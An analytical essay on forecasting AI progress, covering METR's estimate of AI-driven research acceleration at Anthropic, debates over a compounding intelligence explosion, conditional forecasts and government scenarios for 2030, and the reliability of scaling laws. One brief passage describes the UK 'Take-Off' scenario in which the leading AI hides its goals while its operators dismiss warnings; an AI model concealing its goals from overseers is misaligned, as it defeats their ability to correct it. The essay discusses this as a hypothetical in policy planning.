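The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By METR's estimate, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical error under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the interval. The interval alone would have made 1.4 look very unlikely, but a reasonable change in the choice of models produced it. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its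 models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Estimates of the pace of AI progress also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers.

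Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

The width of METR's range matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. A point estimate of 2 supports that reading, but with 1.3 and 3 both plausible, it would be safer to say that the company may well have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from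 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly cautious about earlier models, calling it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The exact number depends on how one takes 80% of a doubling. Doing so on a logarithmic scale gives $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, while taking 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8. Both figures were far above what the group had expected. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected too small a speed-up, only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

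For its first revision, the group left the equations and distributions alone and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Out of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have shown a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{inputs} \mid \text{match}) \propto P(\text{inputs}) \times P(\text{match} \mid \text{inputs})$$

Combinations of inputs that often lead to a match become more probable, and those that never lead to one drop out. The surviving futures usually had more capable AI than the group had thought likely. In the median surviving future, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. AI at that level needs little further progress to reach SAR, and the median date for SAR was February 2027.

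Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November had been climbing faster than that, so the second condition moved the dates later. The team also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
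| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity gains, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Every member of the group expected SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

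A weakness of the February 2027 median is that the filter used only one number from METR's wide range. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's figures of 1.3 and 3 become speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising and would probably have led to later dates. Weighting each future by how well it fits METR's whole range would carry that uncertainty through to the result.

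### Does the acceleration compound?

How soon AI gets from automating research to exceeding top experts depends heavily on whether the speed-up in research leads to further speed-ups. Cotra argues that it could, starting with the question of how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double overall progress.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. Had compute and algorithms contributed equally before, algorithms would now need to improve three times as fast. Had algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
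2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **From starting the acceleration to sustaining it.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's guess for the present is a speed-up of about 10.

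Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is surprisingly close. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If compute and algorithms contributed equally in the past, the first two steps turn METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 25. The ratio between the top and bottom of the range grows from about 2.3 to about 10.

Most other estimates of the labour speed-up are older and lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools in the spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even those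 answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold labour speed-up very unlikely at the time.

If today's AI speeds up researchers tenfold, the next model should arrive sooner and speed them up further. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much too weak for that. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified loop shows what this would mean. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement of $r$ per cent. The total improvement from the first 1% is then

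$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

A loop sustains itself only if $r$ is at least 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to an $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2. The first 1% would grow to between 1.11% and 1.25% and then stop.

Naam was writing in September, before METR's assessment, and relied partly on the absence of runaway acceleration in the data. In the simplified loop, a steady 1.7-fold speed-up implies an $r$ of about 0.4. That is two to four times Naam's estimate, but less than half of what the loop would need for runaway acceleration. This figure doesn't settle the argument, because $r$ could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the easy ideas run out.

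Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, raises a different doubt, about what exactly is speeding up. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. Even research on pretraining the current kind of model could be automated in two or three years. Experiments would become far easier, but the resulting models would not be dramatically different in nature. The easiest efficiency gains would also be gone within a few years, so a real acceleration could still fade. METR's finding fits Lambert's view fairly well, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to help most.

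Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages to locate the disagreement more precisely. Better AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected, so the first stage looks much stronger. The next stage depends on whether extra labour helps when compute for experiments doesn't keep up. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute counts against the view that compute was already a severe bottleneck, but compute could still become one later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

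Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, which "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation can only produce futures that its equations allow. If the equations leave out something important, wider input distributions won't make up for it, and the resulting range will omit the chance that the model is wrong.

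The surprise of November 2026 had a forecast probability below 4%. This could mean that the inputs happened to fall in an unlikely part of their ranges, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model is faulty. Filtering the old futures assumes the first explanation. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

Some arithmetic shows how much the third explanation could matter. Suppose that before the assessment a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought the chance would be 25% if the model was wrong. The overall probability was then

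$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.082$$

or about twice the model's own figure. Once the speed-up has happened, confidence in the model should fall from 80% to $0.032/0.082$, or 39%. The filtered futures deserve only that much weight, and most of the new forecast has to come from somewhere else.

Hindcasts, where they are possible, best answer the objection. Farmer and Lafond's method uses errors from thousands of past forecasts, so it includes the effects of trend breaks and of causes that nobody modelled. For the price of solar modules, or for next year's ECI, a forecaster can widen the range until it matches the errors of similar past forecasts. This isn't possible for SAR, because no company has reached it.

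Using several models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's usually was too, and in the same direction. The methods in the SAR table may have the same problem, since most depend on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. The 16 months between their earliest and latest dates are therefore probably a poor guide to the true uncertainty.

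The remaining option is to adjust the range by judgement. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts that weigh its model's output alongside everything else its members know, which acknowledges that the model's range isn't enough. But widening a range by judgement can hide what the forecaster believes. Suppose someone gives even odds that the acceleration compounds and SAR arrives in 2027, or that it fades and SAR arrives around 2033. An 80% interval from 2027 to 2034 would accurately reflect the uncertainty, but its midpoint is 2030, a year in which that person doesn't expect SAR to arrive.

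## The case for conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecaster undecided between SAR in 2027 and SAR around 2033 could avoid the misleading midpoint by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that the acceleration compounds and one assuming that it fades. People who favour conditional forecasts would do this routinely. They claim that the largest uncertainties about AI concern which conditions will hold, such as whether computing power keeps growing or whether AI speeds up its own research. They also claim that decision-makers need to know what follows from each condition, because the right response may differ and their decisions may change how likely each condition is.

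The ECI projections for the end of 2028 somewhat support the first claim, because they depended much more on whether the faster rate of progress lasts than on how the forecaster treated the newest model.

### What a probability leaves out

Sarma and colleagues mainly argue for the second claim. If a forecaster tells an official that an event has a 20% chance, the official still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the expected path of AI would change with different levels of investment or a different diplomatic strategy.

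They also want governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, especially those that nobody has prepared for. In AI policy, this approach separates measures that are useful in almost any future, such as giving governments the expertise to test AI systems, from measures whose value depends on timing. Strict safety requirements in the near term make most sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is gradual.

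Policy games that RAND held in 2024 give some evidence that the conditions people assume affect their decisions. The participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing triggers in advance. These are observable events that would make planners revisit their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger needs to specify a success rate, because the rate chosen affects when the trigger would be met. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) that the best models in September could do tasks of over 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. If both horizons double every four months, models would reach 80 hours,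 or two working weeks, in mid-2027 at the 50% rate and in spring 2028 at the 80% rate.

Elsewhere Sarma and colleagues are less confident about triggers. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy much. They therefore advise against committing to a specific response in advance. Their caution is understandable, but a trigger with no planned response only gives policymakers another statistic to watch.

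Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text under researchers' direction. The researchers found invented references and overstated claims in the drafts, revised the text and checked every citation before publication. The argument for conditional questions doesn't depend on who wrote it. A larger weakness is that the report recommends preparing for a range of futures but mostly assumes AI will keep improving and doesn't develop a scenario in which progress stagnates.

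### One probability, three worlds

Suppose a forecaster considers three paths to 2030 and combines them into one overall chance that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by then. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Probability of the path | Chance of the milestone on that path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Progress continues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
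| Progress accelerates | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.555** |

The overall forecast for the milestone is 55.5%, but its chance is close to that in only the middle one of the three scenarios. The milestone is unlikely in the slow scenario and almost certain in the fast one.

A second forecaster could agree with every number in the third column, give the three paths probabilities of 42.5%, 7.5% and 50%, and reach the same total of 55.5%. The first forecaster mostly expects present trends to continue, while the second thinks they will almost certainly break, in one direction or the other.

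The difference affects what each forecaster should do. Suppose a government can spend 40 units on emergency measures that would prevent a loss of 100 if progress accelerates and would achieve nothing otherwise. The first forecaster expects the measures to save 30 units on average, so they aren't worth the cost. The second expects them to save 50, so they are. The forecasters should also respond differently to new evidence. If both learn that progress won't slow, the first should raise the probability of the milestone to 67% and the second to 89%. Someone who saw only the original 55.5% couldn't have predicted either change.

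The scenario weights are usually the weakest part of a conditional forecast. 80,000 Hours gives rough probabilities for three futures: 40% for AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of fairly normal life with much better AI tools. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. In the first forecaster's table, moving 25 points from acceleration to slowdown would cut the overall probability from 55.5% to 34%. The conditional probabilities for each path would stay the same, so they may be more useful to publish.

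### If the inputs stop growing so fast

Growth in inputs is one of the easier conditions to study, because chips, power stations and researchers are easier to count than ideas. Epoch AI's figures already showed that training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips. 80,000 Hours adds that this stock can grow only so fast and that the supply of researchers is limited, and expects both limits to start constraining growth between about 2028 and the early 2030s.

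The compute available for training and running AI has been roughly tripling each year, partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could switch advanced production from mobile phones to AI. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. Once that share doubles, growth will depend on building new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, working at its limit, might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, total compute would grow by a factor of $1.2 \times 1.3$, or 1.56, a year.

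Electricity could also become a constraint. If sales continue at their current rate, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use at least 40%.

Because better algorithms get harder to find, keeping up the pace also takes more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. The organization 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to last until the end of the decade and then slow, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

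If only compute slows, 80,000 Hours estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five. If the workforce slows dramatically as well, it would take five to seven. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If compute growth falls to 1.56-fold while algorithms keep their pace, effective compute grows about 4.7-fold, and two years of progress takes

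$$2 \times \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 4.68} \approx 2.8 \text{ years}$$

If algorithmic progress also falls to 1.56-fold, two years of progress would take about 4.9 years. Algorithmic progress could slow even with plenty of researchers, because they need compute to test their ideas.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies the same reasoning to METR's time horizon. Citing work by Whitfill and colleagues, it notes that much of the horizon's growth may come from growth in compute, so it may slow when compute growth slows. If the horizon doubles each time effective compute rises by a fixed factor, the calculation above gives three conditional forecasts, each starting from a horizon of 16 hours and a four-month doubling time.

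| Condition | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep their pace | 4 months | 1,020 hours |
| Compute growth slows, algorithms keep their pace | 5.7 months | 300 hours |
| Both slow | 9.9 months | 86 hours |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than three, entirely because of how much algorithmic progress is assumed to depend on compute. A forecaster who says only that "compute will slow" therefore leaves out a condition that matters about as much as the slowdown.

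80,000 Hours concludes that either AI becomes able to sustain or accelerate its own progress by around 2030, or progress slows. If AI that can contribute substantially to research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the chance of it arriving in any later year drops. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the next 20 years would miss this drop.

80,000 Hours acknowledges a middle outcome, in which AI offsets part of the slowdown without producing runaway growth. The limits on chips and electricity may also ease. With trillions of dollars in AI revenue at stake, TSMC could invest far more than the $150 billion it has spent over the past five years, and AI companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity because it makes up little of their costs. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which makes a slowdown in algorithmic progress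 less likely, but better algorithms would not increase chip-making capacity.

### Two sets of scenarios for 2030

In 2026, two official bodies published scenarios for AI in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Government Office for Science published five for British policymakers.

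Hobbs and colleagues concentrate on what AI will be able to do. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended existing trends, using evidence up to October 2025. They described each outcome using the OECD's scales for nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on which 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. If progress stalls, those scores stay the same until 2030. If it slows, language rises to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and critical thinking rise from 2 to 3. Each scenario also has variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as a slowdown with surprisingly good robots.

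The Government Office for Science's scenarios also cover effects on society. For its first set, developed in 2023, it chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, for 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. In 2026 it rewrote the scenarios around six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The scenarios assume no intervention by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them.

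| Path | What would have to happen, according to the OECD paper | What would have to happen in the UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Scaling or reasoning training stops producing gains, or inputs or investment dry up, and no major innovation fills the gap | No such scenario |
| Slowdown | Existing methods mature, and gains become smaller and more expensive | Compute runs short after 2028, along with good data and ideas (*Slow Burn*), or because conflict disrupts chip supplies (*Open Frontier*) |
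| Continuation | Training runs keep growing, or new algorithms matter as much as those of the past decade | Existing designs keep scaling, with better algorithms and better software around the models (*Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy*) |
| Acceleration | Larger training runs, algorithmic breakthroughs and help from AI combine | AI automates AI research and rapidly improves itself while scaling continues (*Take-Off*) |

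The two papers agree fairly closely on continuation, which both describe as AI completing tasks that take a person about a month. They differ most on the lowest level of capability they consider. Hobbs and colleagues consider it plausible that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was in 2025. In the UK scenarios, even the lowest capability score describes AI that is substantially better than in 2026, writes nearly all code and outperforms experts wherever a computer can check the answers.

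The OECD and UK scenarios also give breakthroughs different roles. In the OECD paper, progress stalls only if no advance on the scale of the transformer comes along, and Hobbs and colleagues count the past rate of such advances as a reason to doubt even a slowdown. None of the UK paths to 2030 needs a new architecture. One becomes important only after *Slow Burn*, when the slowdown suggests that existing designs aren't enough and developers look for others, perhaps ones that depend less on scaling. The Government Office for Science warns that sudden breakthroughs could then catch institutions off guard. A later jump might therefore do more damage after a slowdown, because people have stopped expecting it.

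The strongest support for using scenarios comes from comparing *Augmented Growth* with *Transformation Economy*. AI has the same capability score in both, 3 out of 5. In the first, people stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear and unemployment remains stable. In the second, companies automate most jobs that people can do remotely, only half of those displaced find new work, and unemployment rises to recession levels. An employment minister therefore couldn't know which of these to expect from a forecast of AI's abilities alone, even a perfect one.

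Neither the Government Office for Science nor Hobbs and colleagues assign probabilities. The Office put likelihoods outside the scope of its work. Hobbs and colleagues say the uncertainty is too great, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

### Which conditions are worth asking about?

A forecast can be conditioned on any number of things, but most of them would hardly change it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find the ones that would.

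The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other questions. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened. This produced a tree of conditions for each person. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change depending on whether it happened.

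From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how far the answer would be expected to move a forecast. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. So does a likely event that would barely change anyone's mind. A simple version of the idea, for a condition $C$ and an outcome $U$, is

$$P(C)\,\bigl|P(U \mid C) - P(U)\bigr| + P(\text{not } C)\,\bigl|P(U \mid \text{not } C) - P(U)\bigr|$$

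In the first forecaster's table, finding out whether progress will slow would move the 55.5% forecast by an average of 18 percentage points. Finding out whether progress will accelerate would move it by an average of 24 points, so that is the better question. Finding out whether an event with a 1% chance of happening will occur would move the forecast by only about one point on average, even if the event would make the milestone impossible.

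McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average ($p = .025$). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

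The ninefold difference depends on eight people's quick estimates of very small probabilities far in the future. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because people on the platforms choose questions that interest them, while the interviewers had asked specifically for events that would change someone's mind about extinction. Finally, the scores measure how much forecasters expect to update, and it won't be clear whether they actually update that way until the events happen or fail to happen, mostly from 2030 onwards.

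The study also found weak evidence that the most useful questions differ between groups of forecasters. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical of the danger, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The more worried experts preferred questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had made AI safe. For forecasts of AI progress, this suggests that sceptics and believers should choose conditions together, because otherwise each side may collect evidence that the other doesn't find relevant.

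### Detailed stories can feel too likely

Adding detail to a story often makes it easier to imagine, but it can't make the story more probable, because every extra detail is another thing that has to come true. Thinking that the more detailed story is more probable is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

*Take-Off* describes AI surpassing human experts and adds five details: an American public–private partnership controls the best systems, China nationalises its AI industry, the leading AI hides its goals, its operators dismiss the warnings, and unemployment rises above recession levels. If each detail had a 70% chance given everything before it, the chance of all five would be $0.7^5$, or about 17%, even if the acceleration were certain.

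Scenario authors can reply that nobody should expect a scenario to come true as a whole. The Government Office for Science says the real future will contain elements of each of its scenarios and could move from one to another. Details also make a scenario more useful. A health department can't do much with the statement that AI progress continues, but it can test its staffing plan against a scenario in which patients trust AI diagnoses and young doctors can no longer find entry-level work.

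That reply is convincing when officials use several contrasting scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan, but less so when a single story circulates by itself. One remedy is to keep the story separate from the forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, AI 2027 does this by exploring one possible path in depth and leaving forecasts of the main outcomes to separate publications.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

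The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 range from a plateau to AI that surpasses people at almost everything. If the OECD calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities, almost no outcome could prove it wrong. A forecaster who publishes a narrow range is much more likely to be proved wrong.

But scenarios that include numbers can be proved wrong. In the stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that task lengths would level off at twice their 2025 values, which gave a limit of four hours for software engineering in mid-2030. Sarma and colleagues report that METR had measured a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 by December 2025, two months before the OECD paper came out. The slowdown scenario has a figure of two days. If that means two eight-hour working days, the best models passed it in September 2026, almost four years early. The stall that the paper described did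 not happen, though progress could still stall at a higher level.

The Government Office for Science leaves out probabilities, arguing that some uncertainty can't be quantified because people don't know the full range of possibilities. This is reasonable for testing whether a plan is robust. If a cheap change would stop a policy from failing in the *Open Frontier* scenario, an official should probably make it, whether that scenario has a 10% or a 40% chance.

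Governments do, however, need at least a rough probability of a scenario to decide how much to spend on expensive measures for it. In the earlier example, the emergency measures were worth buying at a 50% chance of acceleration but not at 30%. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would cost more than preparing too much. They also give the objection that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always some possible catastrophe to prevent.

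Leaving out probabilities may also leave readers to judge for themselves how likely each scenario is. When Britain's health department adapted the UK scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, because those would put the health system under the most pressure. That was a sensible way to look for weak points. But if the department uses the results to guide its budget, it will in effect give the two slowdown scenarios no weight, without anyone having argued that they were unlikely.

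Numbers also reveal disagreements that scenarios can hide. Two officials may both call *Slow Burn* plausible when one means 5% and the other means 50%. Conditional forecasts are also easier to check than scenarios because they use numbers, although a forecast can't be scored in the usual way if its condition never occurs.

### A condition is not always a cause

The most important objection for policy is that a conditional probability doesn't measure the effect of making the condition true. Suppose forecasters say that AI is much less likely to reach some milestone if compute growth slows. A government can't conclude from this that limiting compute would greatly delay the milestone, because compute growth could also slow when research is going badly and investors are losing interest, which would make the slowdown partly a result of poor progress.

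The mistake can be large. Suppose, for example, there is a 60% chance that current research is promising and a 40% chance that it is disappointing.

| State of research | Chance that compute slows | Milestone if compute slows | Milestone if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising (60%) | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Disappointing (40%) | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Most compute slowdowns happen when research is disappointing. The chance of reaching the milestone is 20% in futures where compute slows and 66% in futures where it doesn't. That difference of 46 percentage points looks like a huge effect.

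Now suppose a government slows compute by law, whatever the state of research. Researchers write this as $do(\text{slow})$ to distinguish it from a slowdown that happens for other reasons:

$$P(\text{milestone} \mid do(\text{slow})) = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

If the government instead made sure compute kept growing, the chance would be $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. The policy therefore reduces the chance by 16 points, about a third of the reduction the conditional forecasts seemed to imply.

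This is a problem for Sarma and colleagues, who advise using conditional questions to show how a decision would change the outcome. Accurate answers to those questions could still mislead the official who asked them. It helps to specify the cause, for example by replacing "if compute growth slows" with "if governments cap the size of training runs in 2027 while private investment is still rising". The answers then depend less on what the slowdown reveals about research. A model with separate terms for compute, algorithms and labour can isolate the effect of a decision better, because its user can change one input and hold the others fixed, though the result is only as good as the assumed links between them.

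Someone who wants to prepare for a slowdown but can't cause or prevent it should still use the ordinary conditional forecast. A pension fund that sees compute growth falling in 2029 should use the 20% figure, because the fall is evidence that research may be in trouble, while a government deciding whether to impose the fall should use the 40% figure.

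## Where scaling relationships hold and where they break

To forecast what happens to AI if compute growth falls in 2029, forecasters need a rule for turning compute into ability, which they take from past data. Those who extend a single trend or simulate a range of futures also rely on past relationships, and the three groups disagree about how far to trust them. These relationships can fail because a lower training loss may not improve results on a particular task, or because a trend that held for several years may change.

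### From training loss to tasks

Scaling laws predict loss well near the range of the fitted runs. But nobody uses a model for its loss, so researchers have looked for a second formula that turns loss into a score on a task. A common candidate is

$$\text{score} = a\,e^{-cL} + b$$

where $L$ is the loss on validation text, which is text held back from training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each task. If $c$ is 1, cutting the loss from 3 to 2.5 multiplies the part of the score above $b$ by about 1.65, and cutting it from 2.5 to 2 does so again. A plot of scores against $e^{-cL}$ should then form a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models.

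In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study that had tested models on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). The other 28 showed five kinds of irregular behaviour.

| Pattern | What the score does as models improve at predicting text | Problem for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises along the fitted curve | None, while the curve continues |
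| Inverse | Falls | Better models do worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Small models can point the wrong way |
| Noisy | Follows a trend, but with large jumps around it | The slope is very uncertain |
| Trendless | Shows no consistent change | There is nothing to extend |
| Breakthrough | Stays low, then rises steeply | Small models give little warning |

Inverse scaling, where larger models score worse, can happen when a test penalises good text prediction. Suppose a test asks for a new ending to a famous proverb. A larger model has learned the familiar ending better, so it may be more likely to give that ending instead. If even larger models follow instructions well enough to give a new ending, scores rise again and the trend becomes nonmonotonic.

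A breakthrough sometimes comes from the way a test awards marks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model independently gets each one right with probability $q$. Its chance of completing the task is $q^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $q$ is 0.5, 3% when $q$ is 0.7, 35% when $q$ is 0.9 and 90% when $q$ is 0.99. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like almost no progress followed by a leap. Marking each step separately would remove the leap. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the metric smooths out some breakthroughs but not others.

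An apparent lack of trend can also mean that the models were too similar. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to show no trend in one set of experiments, but a trend was visible in a second set that covered a wider range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both sets of experiments, and they present three on which the trend looked different. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The two sets differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. So 39% is a poor estimate of how many tasks scale predictably in general, since other researchers testing the same tasks could have got another figure. It does show that irregular scaling is common on well-known tests, so a forecaster should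 check that a task has a clean trend before extending it.

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same validation text, and the choice of that text can change which models do better for a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better for a given loss when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was text in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models did much better when it was the programming text.

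Both comparisons used the same models and test scores. The likely explanation is that models trained on web pages are bad at predicting code, so their loss on code makes them look weaker than they are. Their scores on an English test then seem high for that loss.

### What loss can predict

Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer.

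That finding is compatible with the 2025 results. Two models with the same loss should get about the same score on a task, but we can't infer the score at a loss that no model has reached, and the curve connecting loss to score could still jump or turn downwards. The finding is therefore most useful to a developer choosing between two designs. It helps less with a forecast several years ahead, because developers change their training text between generations and then add reinforcement learning, whose effects the pretraining loss can't capture.

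The 2026 paper also shows that an apparent break can be a failure of measurement. Earlier reviews had found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. Whether the laws held depended mostly on how carefully they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

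Small models need a longer search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would have about a 28% chance of finding a good combination for the smallest models and a 73% chance for the larger ones. Too short a search makes small models look worse than they should next to large ones, which distorts the slope.

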